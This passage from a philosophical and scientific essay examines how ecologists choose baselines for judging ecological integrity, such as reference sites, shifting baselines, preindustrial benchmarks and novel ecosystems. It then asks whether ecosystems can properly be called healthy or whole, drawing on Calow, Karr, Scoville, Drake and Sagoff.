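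An agency may set a historical baseline in its policy but measure sites against a different one. The US National Wildlife Refuge System defines ecological health as the extent to which conditions have changed from historic ones, which is closer to what Karr means by integrity. In *Biological Diversity, Ecological Health and Condition of Aquatic Assemblages* (2015), Simon, Morris and colleagues assessed three of the system's refuges in southern Indiana. They scored the fish with an index calibrated on 200 of the least impacted sites in the Eastern Corn Belt Plain, a heavily farmed region. They call this approach conservative because pristine streams there are scarce or may no longer exist. A refuge could therefore score highly by matching the best streams in the region, even if both had changed greatly from historic conditions.

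### The best sites left

Least-disturbed sites are useful as a baseline because biologists can sample them with the same nets, in the same season and under the same climate as the site they want to judge. To choose them, biologists need a survey of the region and some way to decide which sites people have disturbed least.

Choosing reference sites is difficult because a site with a history of contamination can still have high fish scores. Of the three Indiana refuges, Big Oaks had the highest average fish score, 41. It includes part of a former military proving ground contaminated with metals and depleted uranium, where crews had to sample from bridges because of unexploded ordnance. Big Oaks would be rejected if reference sites had to have a clean history. It might be accepted if they were chosen for their fish, but that method is circular because the index is meant to judge the fish against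 an independent standard.

Biologists sort streams into types because a sandy plains stream and a rocky hill stream naturally hold different animals, but this sorting can also lower the standard by accident. Suppose ploughing has washed fine sediment into half the streams of a region. A statistical program may then pick out "silty streams" as a type, and biologists will compare each silty stream only with other silty ones. Dyer, Dvorett and Flotemersch (2025), in *Using natural landscape and instream habitat to identify stream reference groups*, warn that this gives badly managed streams a more lenient standard. A stream that already meets the lower standard may also score no higher after farmers stop ploughing or replant the banks, even if its condition has improved.

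Dyer and colleagues were replacing the 13 regional groups that Oklahoma used for its streams, some of which covered too little land to contain enough reference sites. They first grouped streams by climate and geology, then split each group by features such as stream bed, pool depth and watershed size. This produced six groups, including silty, pool-filled valley streams in both the east and the west of the state. Because a silty bed can be natural or result from ploughing, they checked the groups against common human influences and concluded that those influences had not created the groups.

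Even well-chosen reference sites can decline. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. Agencies that monitor a region can repeat the mistake if they recalculate the expected maximum at every survey. In the next invented example, the best remaining sites lose two-thirds of their species over three surveys. One ordinary stream declines with them and another does not change.

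| Survey | Maximum at the best sites | Declining stream | Unchanged stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 21 species → 5 | 9 species → 1 |
| Second | 18 | 13 species → 5 | 9 species → 3 |
| Third | 10 | 7 species → 5 | 9 species → 5 |

The declining stream has lost 14 of its 21 species and keeps a perfect score. The unchanged stream appears to have recovered completely.

An agency can prevent this by keeping the maximum from the first survey. The declining stream would then fall from 5 to 3 at the second survey and to 1 at the third, and the unchanged stream would stay at 1. But a fixed baseline includes any damage the best sites had already suffered by the first survey. Any later natural change, such as a run of dry decades, also counts as a loss.

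### The best that people could manage

Managers can rarely restore a city stream to its condition before the city was built, so they may compare it with the best state attainable under present land use. They then need evidence of what good management can achieve, usually from restoration projects or a model.

Kilgour and Stanfield (2006) used hindcasting to estimate what condition streams in the Canadian part of the Lake Ontario region would be in with little development. They related measures of stream condition to the percentage of hard surface, such as roads and roofs, in the land around each stream, then used the fitted relation to calculate the condition expected at a low percentage. The difference between that condition and the stream's present condition is an estimate of the damage.

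Suppose the sites in such a study range from 5 to 40 percent hard surface, and the fitted line is

expected score = 52 − 0.5 × percentage of hard surface

A typical stream with 30 percent hard surface scores 37. At 5 percent, its expected score would be 49.5, so development has lowered its score by about 12.5 points. If the city could realistically cut the hard surface to 20 percent, the best attainable score would be 42.

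The method uses damaged sites and needs few undisturbed ones, but Kilgour and Stanfield warn that it cannot predict conditions outside the range of the data. The line gives 52 for a stream with no hard surface, though the study included no such stream. If the first few roads cause most of the harm, the true figure is higher.

The best attainable state also depends on how much people are willing to change. A city that refuses to remove any car parks has a lower attainable state than one that would remove half of them, so its streams will look better against that baseline. Comparing a stream with its best attainable state is useful for judging whether managers have done what they could, but much less useful for judging how much of the natural community is left. An agency that reports only this comparison can make a poor stream look healthy.

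### A range instead of a date

Each of these baselines can be a single state, but undisturbed ecosystems vary. The historical range of variability is the span of states an ecosystem passed through during a chosen past period. According to Lisle and colleagues, ecologists working in North America mostly study the period before and after European settlement. They expect the range to include floods, fires and volcanic eruptions, because every ecosystem is at some stage of recovery from its last major disturbance.

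Defining a baseline as a range of past conditions requires more evidence than choosing a single date. Ecologists need a long series of observations or natural archives such as tree rings, charcoal and sediment, and these archives record some properties better than others. Tree rings, for example, can date a fire from three centuries ago but cannot show what share of the fish in a nearby stream were omnivores.

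Present-day surveys show how much a single sample could mislead. At the Muscatatuck refuge, Simon and colleagues found an average fish score of 31 in June and 40 later in the summer. Karr and colleagues had treated a 4-point difference at a site as enough to conclude that it had changed. Someone comparing an old June sample with a recent one from later in the summer could believe that the refuge had improved, when the season accounted for the difference.

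The length of the chosen period also affects the assessment. Suppose old forest covered between 40 and 70 percent of a valley over the past 300 years, and between 15 and 80 percent over the past 3,000. If it now covers 30 percent, the valley is outside the 300-year range but inside the 3,000-year range. Extending the period can only widen the range, so a manager who wants to permit more logging has a reason to choose a longer period.

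The historical range also depends on the size of the area. A fire can kill all the old trees on a single hillside, so the range for old forest there may run from 0 to 100 percent, and no present value would fall outside it. Across a large region, the total varies less because some valleys regrow while others burn. A value within the range can still be a concern. A forest that loggers permanently keep at 20 percent old forest differs from one that briefly fell to 20 percent after an exceptional fire, even though both values are within the historical range. The comparison therefore has to include how long each state lasted and how often it recurred.

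### Does it matter who caused a change?

Angermeier and Karr treat departures from a baseline as changes in integrity when people cause them, but not when they are natural. They accept that an ecosystem can develop in several ways, depending on how it started, what lives nearby, and the order in which important events happen. On rocky shores, for example, coastal currents affect which species are common, so a shore with more barnacles than its neighbour has not lost integrity if currents explain the difference.

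Their rule conflicts with Henry Regier's 1993 proposal that states other than naturally evolved ones could also be benchmarks for integrity. Angermeier and Karr reply that people may want such states for their beauty or usefulness, but cannot base an objective assessment on them. They argue that human changes are often faster and more severe than natural ones, and that native species' limits of tolerance are an objective benchmark. A dam, for instance, reduces fish populations adapted to the river's natural flow. They concede that human influence has made naturally evolved conditions hard to describe, and expect this to get worse.

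Suppose two streams once held the same fish. In the first, silt from a badly built farm road buried the gravel, and three species that spawn there disappeared. In the second, silt from a landslide did the same. The streams now have the same fish, the same silt and the same flow to wash it away, and they are equally far from the nearest surviving population of each missing species. Karr's index and O/E would give them equal scores, but under Angermeier and Karr's rule, only the stream below the road has lost integrity.

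This is a problem for Karr because his own definition doesn't support treating the two streams differently, as the rule does. The definition compares a site's community with that of natural habitat in the region. If streams struck by landslides count as natural habitat, the stream below the road is comparable to one of them and passes. If they don't count, both streams fail.

One defence is that such pairs hardly ever occur, because a landslide happens once, whereas a road may shed silt every time it rains. This is a good practical point, but the continuing supply of silt is a difference between the streams that a biologist could measure without asking where the silt came from. The same is true of the speed and severity of human changes. If these are what matter, a volcanic eruption would count as more serious than most farming.

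Knowing the cause helps a regulator, who can make the farmer repair the road but has no one to order when the cause is a hillside. That explains why a pollution law should take into account who caused the damage, but it doesn't show that the streams are in different condition.

Angermeier and Karr could still insist that integrity depends partly on history, as the authenticity of a signature depends on who wrote it. In that case, even the most thorough survey of the fish could not measure integrity by itself. Scoville offers a clearer way to take history into account. He judges the degree of integrity on at least two scales: the kind and extent of human influence, and the presence of appropriate species and processes. The two streams would tie on species and processes but differ on human influence. Reporting both results would preserve that information, whereas a single verdict of "integrity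 lost" would not show which of the two had changed.

Climate change makes the rule harder to apply because many causes are now partly human and partly natural. Suppose warming lengthens a drought that dries up a stream and kills fish. People are then responsible for only part of the loss, and Angermeier and Karr do not explain how to separate that part from the rest. An ecologist could try to estimate how many fish would have survived a shorter drought without the warming, but that means predicting events that never happened.

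### Is every baseline arbitrary?

Critics of integrity have a more general objection, which applies even if the cause of every change is known. It has three premises, although its defenders tend to leave the third unstated:

1. Every ecosystem changes, with or without people.
2. No past date has a better claim than the others to be the standard.
3. To measure integrity is to compare a site with its state at some past date.

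Therefore anyone who measures integrity has chosen the standard and has not found it in nature.

*Ecological Restoration in the Light of Ecological History* (2009) points out that climate change has kept moving the targets of restoration over centuries and millennia, which few ecologists would dispute. *Ecosystem integrity is neither real nor valuable* goes much further, arguing that ecosystems change too much across space and time to have integrity at all, and that they look whole to us only because human lives are short.

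Scoville replies that although communities of plants and animals are accidental and temporary, many are quite enduring over a hundred years, which is about the period over which people plan. A forester can reasonably treat a thousand-year-old woodland as lasting, even though a geologist may regard it as fleeting. The reply shows that ecosystems can be stable enough to serve as a standard for a while, but not which one to use.

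The second premise matters because a different baseline can reverse a ranking. Moving a thermometer's zero can't do this, because it changes every reading by the same amount. Suppose trees cover 20 percent of one pasture and 70 percent of another. In 1750, when people regularly burned the land, trees covered 25 percent of it. Without people, they would cover 75 percent. The open pasture is 5 percentage points from the 1750 baseline, and the wooded one is 45 points away. Compared with the baseline without people, the open pasture is 55 points away and the wooded one is 5. Judging which pasture has more integrity therefore requires deciding whether the baseline includes the people who burned the land.

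The third premise is the weakest, since some judgements need no date. Angermeier and Karr say that a forest loses integrity when people cut trees faster than they grow back, because its old stands will disappear. A forester can measure both rates now. But the rates alone would not distinguish a native forest from a plantation of imported pines if both regrew as fast as people cut them. A historical range also avoids a single date, but someone has to choose the period.

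The argument shows that assessors choose a baseline, at least whenever they judge which species belong at a site. Some choices are still better than others, because there is better evidence for some dates, and some dates suit a given question better. Whether a chosen standard can be objective is a separate dispute.

### Scoville's preindustrial benchmark

Scoville tries to justify choosing one period. He divides human activities into those compatible with integrity, which let the appropriate species and processes continue, adapt and evolve in their own way, and those that compromise it, which destroy them through their character, speed or scale. He argues that compromising activities began in earnest with industrialization, which supports using the land's pre-industrial condition as the benchmark.

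Unlike a baseline without people, this benchmark allows for people in the landscape. Scoville considers deer hunting compatible with integrity when hunters do what wolves once did. He takes the same view of controlled burning that replaces earlier fires, including fires that people set. He also wants recognition for indigenous communities whose management has maintained the land. In the example of the two pastures, he would have good reason to prefer the 1750 baseline.

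North America lost many of its large mammals about 11,000 to 12,000 years ago, which complicates the use of a preindustrial baseline. Scoville lists climate change, disease and hunting among the causes, and takes the consensus to be that people were mainly responsible. If so, preindustrial people had already compromised the integrity of the landscape well before 1750.

He answers that such extinctions were relatively rare and usually confined to particular places, while industrial damage is pervasive. The comparison is fair for the speed and reach of pollution or land clearance. It is less convincing for large animals, because waves of extinction followed the arrival of people in several parts of the world. A 1750 baseline leaves out those earlier losses.

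A preindustrial baseline also includes more human change in some places than in others. By 1750 farmers had cleared most of England's original forest, so the baseline there would include a great deal of pasture and ploughed land, while much of the American Midwest was still forest or prairie. Scoville could say that clearing England's forest compromised integrity too, but he would then be judging by the kind of activity, and the date would be only a rough guide to it.

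Judging by the kind of activity requires deciding which species and processes are appropriate. Scoville ordinarily calls a species native if it has lived somewhere for hundreds of years and fits well into the local ecology. He prefers hundreds of years to thousands largely for practical reasons, since a species that left long ago may be extinct, have no suitable habitat left, or disrupt the community that replaced it if it returned. But this period is counted back from the present, so carp, which reached American rivers in the nineteenth century, will eventually meet the time requirement.

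Scoville partly accepts this. He judges each newcomer by whether it displaces its neighbours or disrupts the relations among them. Carp that uproot the plants in a lake would still fail, no matter how long they had been there. He admits that informed people can disagree about how much disruption is too much, and that the community setting the standard changes over time. That makes the standard more tolerant of change, but also lets the baseline shift as Pauly described.

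Scoville argues that a preindustrial benchmark reduces the indeterminacy problem because pockets of preindustrial nature survive and ecologists can study them directly. But these pockets are only the least-disturbed sites of today. Over two centuries their climate has changed and new species have arrived, and they are often on land that nobody wanted to farm. They are good evidence about the past only when they match old records or sediments.

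Scoville concedes "a certain arbitrariness" in the preindustrial benchmark and doesn't think anyone can avoid it entirely. He claims only that the benchmark is practical and not ill-advised. He wants historians to establish a range of past variation instead of an "original" state, and he treats integrity as a matter of degree, so a site can have some of it without matching the benchmark. These sensible qualifications make the choice of 1750 over 1650 or 1850 matter less where the land changed slowly, but not where settlers cleared a forest between those dates.

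### Novel ecosystems

Climate change creates a different problem for historical baselines, because a past community may no longer be able to live at the site. The ecologist Richard Hobbs and several colleagues made this problem central to a long argument about restoration. Hobbs and colleagues (2006) described "novel ecosystems", which have combinations of species that had not occurred before in that type of environment. People cause the change, deliberately or not, but the new community lasts without their help. An abandoned field where imported trees have formed a lasting woodland might qualify, but a farm does not, because its crops need constant care.

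Hobbs and two co-authors (2009) distinguished historic, hybrid and novel ecosystems. A hybrid ecosystem has changed beyond its historical range but keeps some of its original character and could still be restored. A novel one has changed so much that restoring it is impossible or impractical. *Ecological Restoration in the Light of Ecological History* recommends restoring historical ecosystems where they remain viable, while preparing to manage novel ones so that they keep supplying what people need. According to the paper, many historical targets are likely to become unsustainable within decades.

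In *A critique of the ‘novel ecosystem’ concept* (2014), Murcia, Aronson and colleagues reply that nobody has shown where a hybrid ecosystem ends and a novel one begins. Hobbs and his co-authors had called the distinction between historic and novel ecosystems "somewhat arbitrary". Murcia and colleagues argue that crossing an ecological threshold does not make a change irreversible, because restoration has often reversed such changes. They also object that claims about the spread of novel ecosystems rely on coarse maps of roads and settlements. The coffee region of the Colombian Andes looks thoroughly transformed on such maps, yet conservationists are protecting and restoring 208,000 hectares of cloud forest there, and much of the native forest still has its large mammals.

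One analysis of 89 restoration projects found that restored sites had recovered, on average, 80 to 86 percent of the biodiversity and ecosystem services of comparable reference sites. Another found that 621 restored or newly created wetlands reached about 75 percent of reference values within 50 to 100 years. In Western Australia, the mining company Alcoa first replanted its bauxite mines with pines and other imported trees. After decades of research, it now restores jarrah forest whose plants closely resemble those of unmined forest.

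These results refute the claim that restoration is generally futile, but they don't show that people can restore every site, or any site completely. An average of 75 percent after half a century or more leaves a quarter missing, and people presumably choose to restore places where they expect some success. The studies also use present-day reference sites as their baseline, so the figures don't measure what those sites have lost.

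At Lanphere Dunes in California, workers began pulling out European beachgrass and ice plant in 1992. Within five years they had eliminated both from an 11-hectare area, and native plants took over. But the two species keep spreading in from surrounding land, so crews weed every year. The dunes now look much as they are thought to have looked before substantial American settlement, but they probably wouldn't stay that way without this work. They have regained their native community and the moving sand that supports it, but they have not fully regained integrity, which is meant to be a lasting capacity of the place.

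Part of the disagreement is over what "irreversible" means. Backstrom, Hobbs and colleagues (2018) describe supporters of the concept as wanting to manage ecosystems that have crossed "social–ecological thresholds". An ecosystem could cross such a threshold because its native species are extinct, or because nobody will pay to bring them back. Murcia and colleagues think Hobbs's side confuses these cases. The difference matters for a baseline because a shortage of money may be temporary, whereas extinction limits what can be achieved however much is spent.

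Murcia and colleagues also fear that the label will become a "license to trash". Critics writing in Ensia (2015) report that a Colombian sugarcane grower who had illegally cleared forest to the edge of rivers defended himself by appealing to the scientists who developed the concept. Other landowners then boycotted a government project to restore forest along the Cauca River. One case doesn't show how common such abuse is, and people can misuse a sound concept. Still, the grower's defense shows how much can depend on the baseline, since land that was badly damaged compared with intact river forest could be judged acceptable as a new ecosystem that supplied a service.

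Hobbs, Higgs and Harris (2014) accused their critics of misrepresenting them and using evidence selectively. In *Managing the Whole Landscape*, published the same year, Hobbs and colleagues argued that recognizing novel ecosystems need not threaten existing conservation policy, and that managers should consider historical, hybrid and novel systems together. The critics in Ensia welcomed this as a softer position. By then the two sides were closer than their rhetoric suggested, since Murcia and colleagues accept that some damaged ecosystems are not worth restoring and want people to decide case by case.

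Separating the baseline for measuring loss from the target for managing a site would resolve much of the disagreement. If a fish that lived in a lake in 1750 is now extinct everywhere, returning the lake to its 1750 state may be an unrealistic target, but comparison with the 1750 species list still shows the loss. If managers remove the fish from the list because they can't bring it back, the lake's score will rise even though the lake hasn't changed. They could instead keep the list and set a separate, attainable target for the remaining species.

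### Beyond the historical baseline

Some researchers have recently tried to define integrity for ecosystems that will never match their past. Groner, Peeters and Shachak (2026), in *Ecological Integrity of Hybrid Ecosystems in the Anthropocene*, base it on self-organization, the way structure and function arise from local interactions among organisms. They use "hybrid" more broadly than Hobbs does, for any mixture of natural self-organization and human management. The processes they examine include the ability of populations to regulate their own numbers, the organization of food webs, and the presence of several species that can fill the same role. An ecologist could look for these in a city park without knowing what grew there in the past.

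But degraded ecosystems organize themselves too. A reef overgrown with seaweed sustains itself, and a lake full of introduced carp has a working food web. To explain what is wrong with either, an assessor would have to add a goal, such as supplying fish, or compare it with the reef or lake that preceded it. That may be why the literature still uses the past as a baseline. Weissgerber (2026), in *Monitoring ecological integrity to guide ecosystem restoration*, reviewed definitions of integrity and found that they generally still include reference conditions, along with resilience and an ecosystem's composition, structure and function.

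The Danish ecologist Jens-Christian Svenning looks much further back than Scoville. In *Paleo-and Macroecological Perspectives on Biodiversity Dynamics and Recovery in the Anthropocene* (2026), he argues that "deep-time baselines" change how ecologists should understand present losses, because human effects on nature date back to the extinctions of large Pleistocene animals. On such a baseline, a national park that matched its 1750 state exactly could still lack the animals that once grazed it, trampled it and spread its seeds. Svenning also takes new combinations of species seriously, and in *Non-Native Species, Novel Ecosystems, and the Future of Biodiversity* (2026) he describes the present upheaval as the largest global reorganization of living things in millions of years.

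A deep-time baseline avoids treating the world after the extinctions as untouched, but there is less evidence for it and its climate was less like today's. *Uncooling the planet* considers attempts to recreate Pleistocene ecosystems, such as Pleistocene Park in Siberia, whose founders want to bring back the grasslands that mammoths once maintained. Those grasslands developed in a cool climate with little carbon dioxide in the air, but the concentration may pass 550 parts per million later this century. The paper therefore proposes two baselines. Ecologists would use the distant past to list animals to reintroduce, then assess whether each could live in the climate it would face, based on how much heat it can stand and how readily it can change its diet.

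## Are ecosystems the kind of thing that can be whole or healthy?

Choosing a baseline makes sense only if an ecosystem can be more or less whole or healthy. Some critics deny that it can. In their view, a lake can change in many ways, and people can regret the changes, but a lake is not the kind of thing that can be ill.

The critics' main argument compares ecosystems with organisms. A heart that stops pumping is diseased because pumping is its function, and it has that function because animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring. Lakes don't reproduce, so natural selection has never favored some lakes over others. The critics conclude that nothing in a lake has a function, and therefore that nothing in it can malfunction.

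### Suter, Wicklum and Davies, and Calow

Suter put this objection most bluntly in his 1993 critique, which also attacked composite scores. He wrote that ecosystems do not behave like organisms and lack properties of organisms such as health. Lackey (2001), in *Values, Policy, and Ecosystem Health*, quotes Suter's complaint that regulators who rely on "unreal properties" obscure the basis of their decisions and leave more room for arbitrary ones. Lackey also quotes Wicklum and Davies, who wrote in 1995 that "health and integrity are not inherent properties of ecosystems".

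These statements don't explain why only organisms can be healthy. The British biologist Peter Calow had offered a reason a year before Suter, in *Can ecosystems be healthy?* (1992), which distinguishes two senses of the word. In the weak sense, a healthy system is a normal one. In the strong sense, a healthy system is in the state best for its functioning and actively defends that state.

A system can recover from a disturbance without actively defending its state. A thermostat set to 20 degrees brings a cold room back to 20 degrees, and a marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom, but only the thermostat has a setting. Calow calls the thermostat's kind of control active and the marble's kind passive.

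Calow argues that organisms have active control because their genes work as a programme. A programme spreads if it improves its carriers' chances of survival, increases the number of their offspring or shortens the time between broods. An ecosystem doesn't reproduce, so no programme for the whole ecosystem could spread this way. The programmes of its species are also unlikely to combine into one, because selection favours individuals that seize resources even at the expense of the rest of the system. Selection between groups might favour restraint, but he notes that some biologists think it requires very specific conditions. On this argument, a river that recovers from a flood does so without active control. Calow concludes that the strong sense of ecosystem health is misleading at best.

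Calow does think a population can be healthy, since stress that lowers its members' fitness will shrink it. A biologist could therefore find every fish population in a river unhealthy and still have no grounds for calling the river unhealthy in his strong sense.

### Does health depend on selection?

Calow's remarks about medicine give a reason to doubt that it does. He compares Rapport's lists of distress signs with the lists of symptoms that early physicians compiled, and says that treatment became sound only when physicians understood anatomy and physiology. But anatomy and physiology explain how a body works now, and physicians before Darwin could find a leaking heart valve without knowing how hearts evolved.

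A defender of the argument can reply that selection makes the leak a defect whether or not the physician knows it, just as water was H₂O before anyone knew about hydrogen. A variation on a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson tests this reply. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the molecules come together as a living cow. The cow has no ancestors, so selection has not shaped any part of it. If its heart begins to fail, most people would say the cow is ill. Some philosophers still say that its heart has no function, but they must then explain what a vet would be treating.

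Fitness is also an awkward measure of health. If two kinds of animal take equally long to breed, their fitness depends roughly on the chance of surviving to breed multiplied by the number of offspring. An animal with a 50 percent chance and 4 offspring averages 2, and so does one with a 20 percent chance and 10 offspring. Calow himself warns that lower survival doesn't necessarily mean lower fitness, because greater production can make up for it. Pacific salmon are an extreme case, because they stop eating on the way to their spawning grounds and their bodies break down soon after they spawn. Their fitness can be normal even though they are in poor health.

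Dewberry (1995), in *Can We Diagnose the Health of Ecosystems?*, proposes a test of what can be healthy that doesn't mention selection. He wrote this philosophy dissertation after years of assessing streams, mostly for the US Forest Service. He borrows Michael Polanyi's contrast between a thunderstorm and a machine. The laws of physics and chemistry account for everything in a thunderstorm, whereas a machine also has operating principles that make its parts serve a purpose. Dewberry thinks that health applies only to things with at least two such levels of control. He concludes that ecosystems qualify because they can't be reduced to their parts.

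A machine gets its purpose from the people who build it, but an ecosystem might have no purpose, even if it is impossible to explain one species at a time. In that case, no one could determine from its irreducibility which of its states is the healthy one.

### Could selection have shaped ecosystems after all?

Most biologists accept that selection did not shape ecosystems as units, mainly because ecosystems don't reproduce. Some now argue that selection can work through persistence alone. Savannah grasses, for example, burn easily, and the fires kill young trees, which leaves more room for grass. Without this feedback many savannahs would have turned into forest long ago, so those that remain tend to have it.

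But persistence explains less than reproduction does. Hard pebbles outlast soft ones on a beach, so after a thousand years most of the pebbles are hard, but nobody says that the function of their hardness is to resist waves. Animals' offspring inherit small improvements, and later generations can add to them until something as intricate as an eye results. A lake that survives a drought has no offspring to inherit whatever saved it. Calow had already accepted that the ecosystems that persist will be the stable ones, and he still considered their stability passive.

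Other philosophers reject the demand for selection. According to the Gaia hypothesis, living things and their surroundings regulate conditions on Earth, much as a body regulates its temperature. Evolutionary biologists object that the Earth has no offspring and belongs to no population of Earths. Meynell and Lopez, in *Gaia*, reply that this shows only that the Earth is not a "Darwinian individual", the sort of thing that evolves by natural selection. They argue that whether it is an organism is a separate question. If they are right, a lake's lack of offspring doesn't rule out its being an organism, though other things might, such as its lack of a clear edge.

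### Functions that keep a system going

Some philosophers of biology define function without reference to ancestry. On the organisational account, a part has a function if it helps maintain a system that in turn maintains the part. The heart pumps blood, which brings oxygen to the stomach, and the stomach digests the food that keeps the heart alive. The sound of the heartbeat has no function, because an animal with a silent heart would live just as long.

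Ecosystems contain similar loops. Plants in a wood take carbon from the air and build it into leaves. Animals eat some of the leaves, and fungi and bacteria break down what falls to the ground, releasing nutrients that the plants need. Each group helps maintain the others, so each has a function in the wood.

Even fire can have a function in an ecosystem. Scots pines shed their dead lower branches, so in some northern forests fires usually stay near the ground, where they kill young spruces. Without these fires, the spruces would take over and carry flames into the treetops. A volcanic eruption has no function there, even if its ash feeds the trees, because nothing in the forest helps to produce eruptions.

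An ecosystem is then healthy if no failed function threatens its continued existence, or if something else makes up for the failure. Suppose disease kills most of the bees in a meadow. The meadow is still healthy if flies take over the pollination, but not if the plants stop setting seed and it starts to thin out. This holds even if the meadow isn't an organism and has no history of selection.

This shows that ecosystems could have functions without being products of selection, which the organism argument overlooks. But the account only partly supports advocates of ecosystem health, because degraded ecosystems, such as a lake full of introduced carp, may maintain themselves too. The carp muddy the water, which shades out the plants where predatory fish hunt, so more young carp survive. On this account, the carp have a function in the lake, and a manager who removed them to bring back the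 plants would be damaging a healthy system.

### Purposes that people supply

The ecologist John Drake also ties function to selection, but in his account people do the selecting. *Can Ecosystems Malfunction?*, his summary of an essay he published in *Aeon* in 2026, argues that ecosystems, unlike hearts, do not reproduce, have impermanent boundaries, have no goals of their own, and were never shaped by selection as cohesive units. He thinks they can still malfunction once people appropriate them for a purpose. Two examples of genuine malfunction are a wetland that starts to filter less after a town designates it as its water filter, and a forest managed for carbon storage that begins to lose carbon.

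Calow, whom Drake interviewed for the essay, made much the same point in 1992. He wrote that when people set a quality standard for a river and act to keep the river within it, they impose active control from outside.

On Drake's account, what counts as a malfunction depends on who has appropriated the ecosystem. If a farmer drains a bog to grow barley, the field works well as long as the barley grows, and the moss returning would be a malfunction. If acid rain wipes out the fish in a remote lake that nobody has ever used, the lake has not malfunctioned, although Karr's index would show the loss.

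Drake doesn't limit the purposes to practical uses. He writes that ecosystems fail by our standard, in which he includes people's ethics and their concern for the future. People could therefore make it their purpose to leave the remote lake as it was, and losing its fish would then count as a malfunction. But they could not use the malfunction as a reason to care about the lake, since it would be a malfunction only because they already cared. Drake would probably accept this, because he wants environmentalists to admit that the purposes are theirs.

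### Linked processes instead of bodies

The American philosopher J. Baird Callicott avoids the comparison with organisms by regarding ecosystems as nested sets of linked processes, with boundaries in time instead of space. On a forest floor, for example, leaves may rot in a year or two and a fallen trunk in decades, while the soil beneath them takes far longer to form. Callicott understands ecosystem health as the normal occurrence of ecological processes, so an ecosystem can be healthy without a physical boundary like an organism's skin.

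A process can be normal or abnormal whether or not it belongs to a living thing. Glaciologists can say a glacier is melting abnormally fast without thinking it is an organism. Callicott's view therefore avoids the organism argument, but it leads to Calow's weak sense of health, in which "healthy" means "normal", and judging what is normal requires a baseline.

Calow's objections to the weak sense are practical. He discusses the British river model behind the O/E ratio. Someone has to decide which rivers are clean enough to build it from, and the number of missing species may not rise in step with the stress. The model also rests on correlations, so it may fail in places where the causes differ.

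Calow wants an experimentally supported theory that predicts what an undisturbed ecosystem would be like, and he calls the existing theory rudimentary. For instance, it doesn't support a simple rule that more diverse communities are more stable. In the models he cites, a diverse community may be easier to disturb than a simple one, depending on how densely its species are connected.

All of this makes ecosystem health hard to measure, but not incoherent. Rapport says people can learn from medical diagnosis without accepting that an ecosystem is an organism. On the weak sense of health, then, he and Calow disagree mostly about how much ecologists already know. Calow thinks lists of symptoms are poor evidence without a supporting theory, while Rapport is willing to start with the lists.

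Measures such as O/E, the ratio of observed to expected species, require even fewer assumptions about ecosystems. A biologist can report that half the expected species are missing from a stream without supposing that the stream is alive or that its species maintain one another, just as a librarian can report that a third of the catalogued books are missing. The argument that ecosystems aren't organisms doesn't undermine this finding, though it gives the biologist a reason not to call the stream sick.

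### Where does one ecosystem stop?

Critics also doubt that an ecosystem is a definite thing that could be whole. Lackey quotes Kapustka and Landis that "no human has ever seen an ecosystem", and holds that nobody can draw an ecosystem's boundaries without a particular problem in mind. Someone studying salmon might include a river, its tributaries and a stretch of ocean, while someone studying the snails in a pond might include only the pond.

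In *The Ecosystem Illusion* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2000), the philosopher Mark Sagoff reviews a book by the environmental consultant Allan Fitzsimmons and endorses most of its case against the concept of an ecosystem. Sagoff argues that if ecosystems can only be marked off arbitrarily, nobody can identify the same ecosystem later without being arbitrary, and so nobody can establish whether it has survived. If a lake silts up and becomes a fen, one observer may say that the lake ecosystem was fragile and has gone, and another that it was resilient and has developed. Sagoff thinks that the choice depends entirely on the observer.

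This is a serious problem for the organisational account, which calls an ecosystem unhealthy when it fails to maintain itself. Applying this account requires first deciding which changes an ecosystem can undergo and still be the same ecosystem. The question arises far less often for animals, because an animal that has died and rotted is plainly no longer the animal it was.

The fact that people choose an ecosystem's boundaries is less of a problem for measurement, because they don't choose what is found inside them. Governments decide where a country's labour market ends, for example, but not how many people within it are out of work. Karr's index also scores sites, so a biologist can return to the same 100 metres of stream ten years later and compare the catches without settling whether it is still the same ecosystem. However, the result only describes the life in a place and doesn't show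 that the species there form a whole.

Whether ecosystems can be whole or healthy depends partly on how species live together. *Doubts about integrity and stability of ecosystems* points out that physical conditions matter as much as interactions between species in determining which species occur together. Typical relations between species are competition, predation, parasitism and disease, which don't suggest cooperation. The paper also quotes a conservation biologist as saying that "the idea that species live in integrated communities is a myth".

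In Dewberry's account, many ecologists earlier in the twentieth century believed that a community develops towards a fixed final stage, much as an animal grows up, and they used that stage as a standard of health. In the 1970s ecologists recognized how strongly fires and other disturbances shape ecosystems, and many came to see ecosystems as constantly changing, with no standard condition. Dewberry thinks they went too far in abandoning a standard. He has a point, because constant change can follow a pattern. A pine forest that burns every few decades is always changing, but a century without fire would still be abnormal for it.

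Researchers disagree about the rate of change. Mother Jones' *Nature's Ability to Adapt to Human Activities Seems to be Slowing Down* (2026) describes Emmanuel Nwankwo and Axel Rossberg's analysis of hundreds of studies in the BioTIME database. They measured species turnover, the arrival and disappearance of species at a site, over periods of up to five years, and found that it has fallen by a third since the mid-1970s. Maria Dornelas, who heads BioTIME's leadership council, found increasing turnover in two of the database's large long-term surveys and says she has difficulty reconciling the results. Other researchers suspect that the results differ because the studies cover different lengths of time.

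Nwankwo compares nature to an engine that repairs itself by swapping old parts for new ones, so he regards the slowdown in species turnover as a sign of failure. If he is right, the arrival and departure of species is not evidence that an ecosystem lacks integrity, and may even help keep it going. But a body replaces a dead skin cell with another skin cell, whereas a bird species that replaces a lost one in a wood may eat and nest quite differently. Turnover alone also doesn't show that an ecosystem is a whole, since the passengers on a bus change all day without forming a self-repairing system.

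### Does integrity assume a purpose in nature?

Sagoff also charges that people who speak of integrity assume a design in nature. If "nature" means everything that obeys the laws of physics, he writes in the review, it needs no protection, because whatever people do is natural. If it means everything that people have not affected, every human action alters nature, and people can protect it only by leaving it alone. Most conservationists want to permit some human actions and forbid others, so they suppose that nature has a design, which some actions respect and others violate. Sagoff says this idea comes from romantic or theological belief rather than evidence, and that scientists who hold it attribute design to ecosystems without mentioning a Designer.

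In a passage from the same year, which Scoville quotes, Sagoff explains why he finds no design. He argues that natural selection accounts for the structure of a species, but that no comparable force arranges species into communities. Above the level of the species, he writes, nature "pursues no purpose, embodies no end, and develops in no direction". Sagoff therefore thinks that "integrity" has no meaning in biology, though it may have one in theology.

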